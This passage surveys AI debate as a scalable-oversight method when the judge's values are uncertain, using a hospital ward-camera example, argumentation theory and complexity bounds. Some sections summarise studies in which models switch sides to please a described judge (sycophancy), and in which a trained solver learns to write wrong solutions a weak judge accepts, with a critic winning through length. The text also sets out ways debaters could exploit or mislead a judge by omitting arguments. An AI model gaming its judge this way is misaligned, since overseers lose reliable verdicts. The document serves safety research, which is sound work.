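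To apply this to other rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the overall answer has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their sum as small as possible. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. In the example, each of the 60 papers gets a weight of 1/15, so ρ = 4. If Alice's overall claim is false, correcting her false sub-claims would reverse it, so they have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

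If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers qualify, one mistake removes her majority. Then ρ = 50, and Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake. If the claim requires all n sub-claims to be true, ρ = n. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to reject such delicate arguments when each step depends on imprecise human judgement.

When the debate has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs on the order of ρᵈ runs to catch it reliably. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024 per run, and about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every branch would require 90⁵ checks, or about 5.9 billion.

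Alice always wins if she is honest, can answer all the sub-claims, and knows a decomposition with low enough sensitivity. Bob's prescribed strategy works against any false claim, whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning neither has to anticipate what the other will do. They consider this much easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

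They also prove that no protocol with black-box access to the judge can do substantially better on a given tree of sub-claims. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and no question appears twice, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. For ρ = 4, d = 5 levels and 99% reliability, that is at least 1,004 queries. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree.

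### How few judgements are enough

This lower bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only a constant number of human judgements, because the two results count different things. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, so their bound includes every time Bob predicts what the judge would say. They note that on the same problem, doubly-efficient debate could reduce the verifier's queries to one, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree. A debate can therefore need few human judgements while the debaters make an enormous number of predictions.

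*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies another measure of the verifier's work, called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the verifier has to read from the question and the transcript. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob identifies one that he thinks is wrong. The verifier reads log₂ m bits to find out which gate Bob means, then three more to check it, for the gate's output and its two inputs.

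A verifier that reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information allowed for each question length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits, and a randomised verifier can save at most about three bits.

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives a figure of about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, regardless of how complex the problem is. The paper's own upper bound is higher for difficult problems, at about 43 bits if checking the original debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates. That is still very few, but these are bits of text, most of which only tell the verifier where to look, so 43 bits does not mean 43 opinions about health and privacy. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing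 power, and the paper leaves the effect of consulting a human about values as an open problem.

### What a win says about an unknown judge

None of these papers analyses a judge whose preferences are only partly known, so applying their theorems to her is an inference. Each theorem holds for any oracle, but a particular debate consults only one. If a debater can win before an admissible judge, the debater's claim meets the plan's criteria according to that judge's answers, but the same claim might lose before another admissible judge. The theorems therefore provide an actual-judge guarantee. They require access to that judge, whereas the argumentation dialogues require a model of her values.

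But an oracle's answers reflect the judge's mistakes as well as her preferences. If the hospital's judge says no to filming because she wrongly believes the recordings would be public, the theorem treats her answer exactly like a considered preference for privacy.

The judge also has to endorse the plan itself. The hospital's plan counts the falls that would justify filming, but a judge might believe that one serious violation of privacy outweighs any number of prevented falls. She could honestly say yes about 600 falls and still reject the cameras because of one of the other falls. Li and colleagues require people to be able to verify that the rule for combining answers is correct. For a question of preference, this means asking the judge about the rule as well as about each fall.

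A judge with such absolute priorities may also need to be asked many questions. Suppose she would accept cameras only if none of 900 recordings would violate somebody's privacy. A single violation changes the answer, so ρ = 900. Value orderings easily produce rules like this, because a higher value overrides any amount of a lower one. Doubly-efficient debate can still settle this with one question if Bob can recognise the offending recording. Otherwise, finding it by random sampling may take hundreds of attempts.

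The proof of the lower bound also has an implication for uncertain preferences, although Li and colleagues do not present it that way. It starts with one judge and finds a set of questions that the checker is unlikely to ask. It then introduces a second judge who answers those questions differently and agrees with the first on everything else. The two judges reach opposite verdicts on the claim, but a checker that makes m queries can distinguish them with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. A short debate may therefore reveal very little about which judge the checker is consulting, even when the difference between them decides the result.

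This proof allows the judge's answers to follow any pattern. If they follow a complete ordering of three values, there are only six possible orderings, and three comparisons are enough to identify hers. Recording her ordering might therefore be one way around the lower bound, because it reveals some of the black box's structure. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a different kind of structure. According to Li and colleagues, its method works if the oracle has a simple algebraic form or if the computation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers. The method then needs only one prover, so it doesn't have to assume that two debaters are equally able and one of them is truthful, which the paper describes as unrealistic. Whether real people's preferences have enough structure for either approach is an empirical question.

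### Debaters who misjudge the judge

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the aim of this research to that of cryptography, where a proof establishes security under clearly stated assumptions. Doubly-efficient debate assumes that the debaters can consult the same oracle as the verifier. In practice, they have to predict the judge's answers from what they learned in training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this assumption may give the debaters too much power, and leaves open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

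The consequences of a bad prediction depend on the protocol. Suppose both debaters think that the hospital's judge puts health first, but she puts privacy first. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts yes for most of the falls, and Bob expects the same answers, so he doesn't challenge her. Nobody asks the judge anything, so Alice wins with a claim that the judge would reject. The result is valid only for a judge with the priorities that both debaters assumed.

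The protocol based on sampling is more robust here. Every run that reaches the end includes a question for the real judge, and Bob can choose which branch to examine without predicting her answers, so his ignorance of the judge does not weaken the soundness guarantee. Alice, however, can lose through a sincere mistake about the judge. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express his uncertainty about the judge in his probabilities, and Alice gains only if she can tell which way he is wrong. In both protocols, not knowing the judge mainly makes it harder for Alice to win with claims the judge would accept, which is usually a safer failure than certifying claims the judge would reject.

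### A different judge after training

All of this assumes a human is available to answer. In doubly-efficient debate, people answer the verifier's questions during training, but not when the system is in use. The debate still runs, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob does not object. The "actual judge" in the guarantee is therefore whoever supplied the judgements in training. A hospital that buys such a system may get a well-supported account of what the developer's raters would want. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input in their safety case as a requirement separate from the debate protocol.

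The Lipschitz condition gives some protection when the new judge is very similar to the old one. If their chances of saying yes differ by at most 0.02 on every question and K = 4, the probability that the plan returns yes changes by less than 0.08. A claim with a probability of 2/3 under the old judge therefore stays above one half under the new one. But when judges firmly disagree about values, often one always says yes to some question and the other always says no. The difference is then 1, and the condition gives no useful bound.

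Stability gives a different kind of protection, which applies to a population of judges. Suppose the judge used in training says yes for 600 of the 900 falls, and at most 5% of the hospital's staff would disagree with her on any given fall. To reject the cameras under the same plan, a member of staff would have to reverse at least 150 of her 600 yeses. Staff would reverse at most 30 on average, so at most a fifth of them could reverse 150 or more. At least 80% would therefore reach the same verdict as the judge used in training.

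More generally, if at most a fraction ε of a population disagrees with the judge on any one question, at most ρᵈε of them disagree about the final claim. No published source states this result, but it follows from applying the definition of stability at each level. The bound does not provide a guarantee for every judge, and it becomes useless if the staff are evenly divided between health and privacy. It could still help a hospital decide whether to survey its staff before relying on the system.

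### A judge made of several people

Developers usually collect judgements from many raters, so the oracle may not represent any one person. In the caffeine example, the debate depends on the fraction of raters who see a flaw in a study. The theorem treats their disagreement as randomness in a single oracle. This is reasonable if the raters sometimes overlook flaws, but not if they consistently apply different values.

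Suppose the hospital has three identical wards. Half of the raters would put cameras in all of them, and the other half in none. The plan makes a separate query about each ward, and a random rater answers each query. If the three answers are not all the same, the plan returns yes to the claim "some wards should have cameras and others should not". This happens with probability 3/4, above the threshold of 2/3. Alice can therefore win with a policy that every rater would reject.

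The protocol made no error, because the claim is correct for the oracle it consulted. But this oracle answers like a judge who changes her mind about privacy from one ward to the next. Sending all the questions in a debate to the same rater would prevent this, and if she answers consistently, the simpler version of doubly-efficient debate would need to ask her very few questions. But the debaters would then have to predict one particular person's answers, and half of the time the person chosen would be someone who wants no cameras at all.

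## How a debater can exploit an unknown judge

In the example of the three identical wards, Alice could win without misleading anyone, although every rater would reject her policy. Training that rewards a debater only for winning encourages it to look for ways to win like this. A some-judge guarantee leaves many available, because the debater chooses the value ordering, many of the arguments and often the claim itself.

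The ward-camera example shows how a debater can exploit an unknown judge. The privacy argument b (do not record patients) attacks the health argument a (fit cameras) and the money argument e (sell the recordings). Two more arguments promote money, c (the ward cannot afford night staff) and d (hire night staff), and c attacks both b and d. No published source appears to analyse these exploits for a judge whose values are only partly known, so the ward examples and their repairs are inferences from the definitions.

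### A new ordering for every claim

Suppose the hospital holds two debates. In the first, a debater argues for b, the opponent raises c, and the debater wins by ranking privacy above money. In the second, the same debater argues for e, the opponent raises b, and the debater wins by ranking money above privacy. Each win is sound by itself, but no judge accepts both claims.

The debater can do this without planning it. If it receives a reward for each win, it will name whichever preference wins the current debate. A language model that starts each debate with an empty context has no record of its statements in earlier debates.

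The obvious fix is to make earlier commitments binding. Once a debater has won for b by ranking privacy above money, nobody may win a later debate by ranking money above privacy. The rule has to bind both debaters, because otherwise Alice could win for b and Bob could win for e. Under this rule, at least one judge accepts all the winning claims together, as long as no new arguments enter the framework.

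This repair makes the protocol less complete. Suppose the actual judge ranks money first, then privacy, then health. She accepts the cameras because c defeats b. A debater who doesn't know her ranking could use c to argue for the cameras, but may instead win in the simplest way, by ranking health above privacy. This reverses the judge's ranking of the two, and it becomes binding. The next debate is about whether patients may draw the curtains around their beds at night. The argument for allowing this promotes privacy, and the only objection, that nurses couldn't see a patient in trouble, promotes health. The judge would accept the curtains, but no debater can now win the case for them because of the earlier commitment to rank health above privacy.

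If the curtains had come up first, the debater could have won both claims. The debater would have ranked privacy above health, and could then have defended the cameras by playing c and ranking money above privacy.

A less strict rule binds the debaters to the claims they have won but lets them revise the preferences. For each new claim, the proponent supplies one complete ordering under which a judge accepts that claim and all the earlier ones. After the debate about cameras, the ordering money, privacy, health would allow the claim about curtains, and a program could check that ordering in linear time. This rule never blocks a set of claims that some admissible judge accepts together. However, the proponent has to find an ordering that fits a growing list of claims, which is NP-complete even for a single claim. The rule also favours claims debated earlier, which whoever sets the agenda can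 exploit. Once a debater has won for b, nobody can win for e, even if the actual judge ranks money above privacy.

Under either rule, the hospital should keep the debaters' preferences separate from what it knows about the judge. Suppose a debater wins the case for the cameras by playing c and ranking money above privacy, and someone copies that preference into the record. Every judge who still fits the record then accepts e, so selling the recordings appears to have an every-judge guarantee, even though three of the original six judges would reject it.

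### Leaving out an argument

If nobody raises c, nothing attacks b, and support for b rises from three of the six judges to all six. Support for d, the proposal to hire night staff, rises from none to all six because c is the only objection to it. The cameras lose one supporter, the judge who accepts them only because c defeats b.

Omission also weakens the rule about earlier commitments. With c missing, a debater can win for b without naming any preference, then win for e by ranking money above privacy. A judge with that preference accepts both if she considers only the arguments raised. She would not act on both, so a protocol that counts only effective arguments, the ones a judge would act on, still detects the conflict. But that stricter standard does not help with d, which attacks nothing and so is effective for every judge when c is missing.

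An opponent often has good reason to raise c. Kovařík and Carey observe that in a zero-sum debate, any shift in the judge's belief either helps one debater and hurts the other or makes no difference to either. An opponent who wins whenever the judge rejects b should raise c if there is any chance that she ranks money above privacy. Uncertainty about the judge is useful because it gives the opponent a reason to try objections that might not work on her.

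In other situations neither debater has a reason to raise it:

- Both debaters are sure that the judge ranks privacy above money. Argument c would not change her mind, so neither spends a turn on it. The verdict may be right for her, but anyone reading the transcript sees no objection to b and could conclude that every judge would accept it.
- Both debaters give the same answer, as the original game allows. If both say that the hospital should not record patients, c weakens both equally.
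- The debate is not zero-sum. In the proposer-critic format that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. A critic who supports b gains nothing by mentioning c.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a correct verdict does not determine which arguments a debater chose to reach it.

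An opponent may also run out of turns. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters reveal true facts and the judge draws the correct conclusion from them. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the debate ends at the truth, because either debater could reveal everything. With fewer turns, the error can be large. Suppose a second objection to b, which promotes health, is that a patient who fell last month lay undiscovered for hours. If both objections are raised, only the two judges who rank privacy first accept b. An opponent with one turn can raise only one objection, and b will then seem to have three supporters. He will probably pick the objection he expects this particular judge to share, so the hospital learns little about the other judges.

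One repair is to reward a third system for finding arguments the debaters left out. It would add such an argument to the framework and name one ordering under which the argument changes the verdict on the winning claim. For c, it could name the ordering money, privacy, health, because a judge with that ordering accepts b when c is missing and rejects b when c is present. A program can confirm this by evaluating the framework with and without c.

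The drawback is that somebody has to check the new arguments. The reward also encourages fabrication, since a false claim about the ward's budget would be rewarded as much as a true one until somebody checked the accounts. The search can't prove that nothing is missing, however long it goes on.

Raising an objection also does little if the judge does not examine it. Elasky and colleagues tested this without any training, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends its answer unopposed. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge clearly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, by 14 to 16 percentage points with the main prompts. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

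The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judges checked much less after it had spoken and treated its disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique without rebuttals may provide most of the benefit. In the ward, a judge who believes whoever mentions the budget would gain little from hearing c.

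### When it pays to reveal everything

A better solution would be rules under which debaters want to reveal everything they know. Mechanism design is the study of how to design rules that lead self-interested participants to behave as the designer wishes. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to Dung's frameworks. Each participant privately holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. A fixed rule, in their case the grounded extension, then determines which revealed arguments stand. The rule is strategy-proof if each participant does best by revealing everything, whatever the others do. Rahwan and Larson assumed that participants want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, and worked out which patterns of attack make the rule strategy-proof.

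A debater usually cares about one claim and uses the other arguments to support it. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* therefore gives each participant a single "focal" argument. In its first example, argument 1 attacks argument 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4. One participant holds arguments 1 and 4 and wants 4 accepted, while two others hold 2 and 3. If everyone reveals everything, 1 defeats 2, so 3 stands and defeats 4. If the first participant hides argument 1, then 2 stands and defeats 3, so 4 is accepted.

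Hiding an argument helps here because argument 1 indirectly attacks the argument its owner wants accepted. Rahwan and colleagues prove that participants do best by revealing all their arguments if none of these attacks their focal argument, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first participant also holds an argument 5 that attacks 3, then 4 is accepted anyway and there is no reason to hide 1.

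In the ward, a debater who wants b accepted does best to hide c, which attacks b directly. A debater who wants the cameras can safely reveal c, because c affects a only by attacking b, which attacks a. That debater would prefer to hide b, but b's supporters have a strong reason to raise it.

Rahwan and colleagues do not consider values, but their condition also works when the judge is unknown. A value ordering can make attacks fail but cannot create new ones, so if the full framework has no chain with an odd number of attacks from an argument to the claim, no judge's successful attacks contain one either. The debater can therefore tell, without knowing the judge, that revealing the argument is safe. This inference assumes that the admissible judges have complete orderings and that no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, so that each judge's grounded and preferred extensions are the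 same.

The result suggests that choosing the sides carefully could keep debaters from omitting arguments. Suppose one debater wants b accepted, the other wants d accepted, and each cares only about its own claim. Then neither will mention c, which attacks both. If one of them defends the cameras instead, the debate will include c. But to choose the sides this way, the hospital has to know which arguments might matter, and it may be holding the debate to find that out.

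The theorem about focal arguments also assumes that participants can hide arguments but not invent them, because an outside verifier catches and excludes anyone who invents one. Open-ended debates rarely have such a verifier. Mechanism designers usually get to choose the rule that decides the outcome, but Rahwan and Larson note in a chapter on game theory that this rule may be a judge's attitude. The designer then has to work with a rule that nobody has fully written down.

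### Playing the odds

A debater who does not know the judge can still estimate how likely each admissible judge is to preside. Let p(j) be that probability for judge j. If the judge simply accepts or rejects the claim, then:

chance of winning with claim x = the sum of p(j) over all judges j who accept x

If all six judges in the ward example are equally likely, a wins with probability 4/6, and b and e each win with probability 3/6. A debater who only wants to win will propose the cameras.

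However, a judge may accept a proposal that she would not have chosen. Suppose the hospital can adopt only one of the three proposals, and that among those she accepts, each judge would choose the one that promotes her highest value.

| Ranking, highest first | Proposals she accepts | Proposal she would choose |
|---|---|---|
| H, P, M | a, b | a |
| H, M, P | a, e | a |
| P, H, M | b | b |
| P, M, H | b | b |
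| M, H, P | a, e | e |
| M, P, H | a, e | e |

Each proposal is the first choice of exactly two judges, but the debater has the best chance of winning by proposing the cameras. Four of the six judges accept them, including two whose first choice is to sell the recordings. The other two reject the cameras, so the debater loses if either is the actual judge. But if the hospital relies on a some-judge certificate without consulting the actual judge, it may install cameras against the wishes of someone who puts privacy first.

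Competition between debaters does not solve this. Suppose each debater makes a proposal and the judge picks her favorite of those she accepts. Against b, the cameras win before four judges and lose before two. Against e, they win before two and lose before two, and the rest accept neither. Between b and e, each wins before three judges. A debater therefore does at least as well with the cameras as with any other proposal, whatever the opponent proposes. Both debaters may well propose the cameras, and then neither has a reason to tell the judge about the alternatives.

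One fix is to reward a debater only when the judge would choose its proposal over every other. Each of the three proposals then has a 2/6 chance of earning the reward, so the cameras lose their advantage. But the judge now has to compare all the options, including any that nobody is defending, which is work that debate was supposed to save her. When the odds are equal, the reward also gives the debaters little reason to prefer one proposal over another.

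Another repair is to allow conditional answers. A debater could recommend cameras if the judge ranks health first, no recording if she ranks privacy first, and selling the recordings if she ranks money first. This would suit all six judges without the debater having to guess which one is judging. However, each recommendation needs its own defence, and the judge has to know which value she ranks highest. If the best proposal depends on the whole ranking, the number of conditions can grow very quickly.

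In practice, some priorities are usually more common than others, and a debater trained on many people's verdicts would learn roughly how common each one is. A judge with unusual priorities would then keep hearing proposals that suit people with more common ones.

### Modelling the listener

Research on strategic argumentation studies how a debater can use guesses like these. An opponent model is a debater's picture of what the other participant believes, wants and is likely to say. *Arguing Using Opponent Models* (Oren and Norman, 2010) adapts a game-playing algorithm, M\*, to argument. M\* uses such a model to predict the opponent's replies, whereas ordinary game search assumes the opponent always makes the strongest reply.

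*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) develops three versions of this idea. The simplest uses a single model of what the opponent knows, which can include what the opponent thinks the debater knows. The second assigns probabilities to several such models. The third adds "virtual" arguments, which the debater has not thought of but suspects the opponent has. For example, a debater defending b might suspect that the opponent has an objection about costs without knowing that it is c. In the paper's experiments, the richer models improved a debater's performance.

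The judge is the listener who matters most in AI debate, and a debater who doesn't know her values can't know which attacks will succeed. In *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, Grossi and van der Hoek study a closely related problem in which two players are unsure which arguments attack which. They ask whether winning the game still shows that an argument is acceptable. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) models the beliefs of the person a debater is trying to persuade and also her concerns, which are close to values.

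*Modelling Uncertainty in Persuasion* (Hunter, 2013) compares strategies for speakers who are unsure what to believe. One strategy uses only arguments that both the speaker and the listener would find good. Another uses any argument the listener would find good, even if the speaker doesn't. A debater trained only to win has no reason to prefer the first strategy unless it wins more often.

### Models that choose a side to suit the judge

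In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick their side to please the judge. Carro and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their own views. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its prior belief. The researchers discarded any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

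For each remaining question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, one model had put doing one's duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. They then told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend.

The models rarely abandoned their earlier view without a description of the judge, but switched much more often when given one, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 in each). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

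Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the instructions made persuasion the goal, so switching sides was also a sensible way to follow them. In the ward, a debater who read that the judge cared most about privacy would likewise stop supporting cameras and argue against recording. That might be welcome for an actual-judge guarantee if the description is accurate. If it is wrong, the debater has tailored its claim to preferences the judge does not have.

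The experiment does not show whether switching wins more debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided the winners, did not play the judge in the description. It was told to be objective so that the debaters would have a fair chance of persuading it. All four models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their own earlier view, so those that switched may have reduced their chances of winning.

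The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it. On average, its verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time when the debaters spoke simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If so, a debater gains more by guessing which side the judge already favours than by arguing well. But some questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and on those the judge may have been consistent only because one side had much better arguments.

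### Training against a fixed judge

During training, a debater can learn the judge's habits from thousands of verdicts, so it doesn't need a description of the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters learn to exploit a judge in this way. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. The model's reward depended on the judge's verdicts, but the researchers had the correct answers, so they could see when the model was fooling the judge.

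In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell, and so did the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem, and the solver and critic split the reward according to the votes. The judge remained able to recognise correct answers for much longer than in the baseline. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the slightly higher peak less important than accuracy staying there. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop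 training the baseline at its peak.

These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. With the word limit, however, a critic may not have room to explain a complicated objection. They also found that the model exploited a weaker judge sooner, but that giving the solver an extra turn to reply to the critic could compensate for this.

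A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less successful. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the problems were easier and that the starting model could already solve most of them.

Both experiments are about mistakes, because they use mathematics problems, which have correct answers whatever the judge prefers. Exploitation would be harder to detect on a question of values. Training could teach a debater that the judge puts health first and that long speeches impress her. Both lessons would raise its win rate, and the hospital has no answer key for telling which one decided a given debate. The debaters would have learned a great deal about the judge, but the people relying on the result would know no more about her than before.

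A partial check would be to repeat a debate with the same arguments but change their length or order. A verdict based on a preference for health should stay the same, while one based on a weakness for long speeches should change. When Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Repeating debates takes more of the judge's time, though, and only reveals quirks that somebody thought to test for.

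## Learning the judge's preferences and using several judges

Learning an unknown judge's preferences before the debate makes her harder for a debater to exploit. Each recorded preference rules out the admissible judges whose preferences contradict it. This strengthens a some-judge guarantee, because the judge who accepts the claim must come from a smaller set. Once all the remaining judges agree about the claim, a some-judge guarantee is equivalent to an every-judge guarantee.

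In the ward-camera example, four of the six possible judges accept the cameras. Suppose the hospital asks the judge whether she ranks health above privacy. If she says yes, three rankings remain, and she accepts the cameras under all of them. If she says no, three rankings also remain, but she accepts the cameras under only one of them (money, privacy, health, in that order). The hospital can then find out whether she accepts them by asking whether she ranks money above privacy.

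### Choosing what to ask

The hospital could also start by asking the judge whether she ranks money above privacy. If all six rankings are equally likely, either order takes an average of one and a half questions to determine whether she accepts the cameras. Her answer about money and privacy also settles every other argument in the ward, including those for banning recording and for selling the recordings. Asking her to compare health and money doesn't help, because whatever she answers, two of the three remaining rankings lead her to accept the cameras. If the hospital only needs to decide about the cameras, the quickest question is whether she ranks privacy first, since she rejects them only if she does.

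One can find the comparisons that could matter by working backwards from the claim, collecting the arguments that attack it, then the arguments that attack those, and so on. Whenever an attack in this collection runs between two values, that pair of values goes on a list. In the camera example, the list pairs privacy with health and money with privacy. If two judges agree on every listed comparison, the same attacks succeed for both, so they reach the same verdict. This procedure is an inference from the definition of a successful attack, and it assumes, as before, that no cycle of attacks lies within a single value.

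A short list also reduces the risk of error. Ranking ten values takes at most 22 of the 45 possible pairwise comparisons, if they are chosen well. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 36% in 22 answers and 4% in two. A single wrong answer removes the actual judge from the admissible set, so an every-judge guarantee no longer covers her.

Looking only for the decisive comparisons described earlier, which Dunne and Bench-Capon call critical pairs, would miss a useful first question. No pair is critical for the cameras at the start, because a judge can accept them for either of two reasons. Money and privacy become a critical pair only after she has said that she ranks privacy above health.

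Another approach is to hold the debate first and then ask the judge whether she holds the preferences that the winning debater named. If she holds all of them, every judge who remains admissible accepts the claim under the amended dialogue rules. If she doesn't, she may still accept the claim for another reason, so the debater should get a chance to find a different defence.

Waiting until after the debate to ask about preferences also suits judges who form them as they reason. A judge who says in the abstract that health matters more than privacy may change her mind when someone describes a camera above a patient's bed.

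### Recovering preferences from past verdicts

A judge's past verdicts can replace some questions. If she once accepted the sale of recordings despite the privacy objection, she ranks money above privacy. If the hospital knows everything she accepted in that dispute, it can infer her ranking with the algorithm that Dunne and Bench-Capon designed for debaters. For a judge who accepted only the ban on recording and the argument about the cost of night staff, the algorithm shows that she ranks privacy first but does not determine how she orders health and money.

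The hospital has to use the arguments that had been made when the judge decided. If nobody had mentioned privacy, all six judges would have accepted the sale, so the hospital could not learn from her verdict how she ranks privacy.

*Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case in which Tremblay and Abi-Zeid analysed a committee's decision about an environmental project in Québec. They extracted seven values and 20 arguments from the debates. The committee had accepted five of the arguments. They then built 18 candidate frameworks and tested how often each one led to the committee's decision when combined with a ranking of the values. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and even choosing the 18 candidates took several judgement calls.

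Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, work out preferences between arguments instead of values. Given a set of accepted arguments, they apply three rules:

- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one and no other accepted argument attacks it back, the judge prefers the accepted argument.
- If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack it, the judge does not prefer the rejected argument.
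- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one and another accepted argument attacks it back, the judge may have any preference between the two.

Mahesar and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds all the preferences these rules allow and no others. They also apply each result to the framework to check whether it reproduces the accepted set. The number of possible results can grow exponentially with the number of arguments, so they also offer an approximate version.

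A judge might accept the cameras, the argument about cost and the sale of the recordings, but reject the ban on recording and the proposal to hire night staff. The rules allow three preferences for each of the ban's two attacks and two for each of the two attacks by the argument about cost, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations of preferences between arguments. With values attached, the same verdicts show only that she ranks money above privacy, which is far easier to use in the next debate. The method also requires that the accepted arguments do not attack one another, so it can't handle a judge who puts privacy first, because she accepts both the ban on recording and the argument about cost that attacks it.

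### Testing whether value orderings explain the verdicts

All these methods assume that the judge's verdicts follow from some value ordering. Airiau and colleagues study how to test that assumption. In their setup, several people each report which arguments they know of and which attacks they think succeed. The reports are "rationalisable" if a single framework, a single assignment of values to arguments and one value ordering per person would produce all of them.

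Some sets of reports cannot be reconciled, however many values one allows. Suppose one person says that A defeats B, another says that B defeats A, and a third knows both arguments but sees neither defeat. The shared framework must contain both attacks, because in this model people can dismiss attacks but not create them. To dismiss both, the third person would have to rank A's value above B's and B's value above A's, which is impossible. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could detect this immediately and ask her whether she really sees no attack.

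When the shared attacks are known but the values are not, one person's report passes the test if it meets three conditions:

- She upholds only attacks that the shared framework contains.
- The attacks she dismisses do not form a cycle.
- She does not uphold an attack by X on Y if a chain of dismissed attacks also leads from X to Y.

The last condition holds because a judge who dismisses an attack ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If she dismisses every attack in the chain from X to Y, she ranks Y's value above X's, so she must also dismiss X's direct attack on Y. If the values are also fixed, she cannot dismiss an attack between arguments that share a value.

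The difficulty of the test depends on what is known in advance:

| What is known or required | Difficulty of the test |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | Polynomial time |
| The attacks, the values of the arguments, or both | Polynomial time |
| One person, known attacks, a limit on the number of values and a complete ordering | Polynomial time |
| Several people who know the same arguments, and at most two values | Polynomial time |
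| Several people who may know different arguments, and a limit of three or more values | NP-complete |

The hard case includes graph colouring, the problem of colouring the nodes of a network so that linked nodes have different colours. Values correspond to colours. If somebody dismisses an attack, its two arguments must have different values, and the problem is to decide whether a limited number of values is enough. Airiau and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays hard with only two values, or when everyone knows the same arguments.

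The hospital has fixed both the attacks and the values, so it can test each judge separately and quickly. Airiau and colleagues let a person rank values equally or leave them unranked. An admissible judge does neither, so her test is stricter. For every attack between two values, she ranks the attacker's value higher if she upholds the attack and the target's value higher if she dismisses it. If these comparisons contain a cycle or contradict the record, she is not an admissible judge.

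Suppose the judge says that the argument about cost does not defeat the ban on recording, and that the ban does not defeat the sale of recordings. Her first answer ranks privacy above money, and her second ranks money above privacy. She may be inconsistent, or she may have assumed that the hospital would blur patients' faces before selling the recordings, and so thought the privacy objection didn't apply. Airiau and colleagues note that a failed test can mean that people interpret arguments differently, attach different values to them, or have preferences of a kind the model does not allow. Where the test fails gives a clue about which explanation is right.

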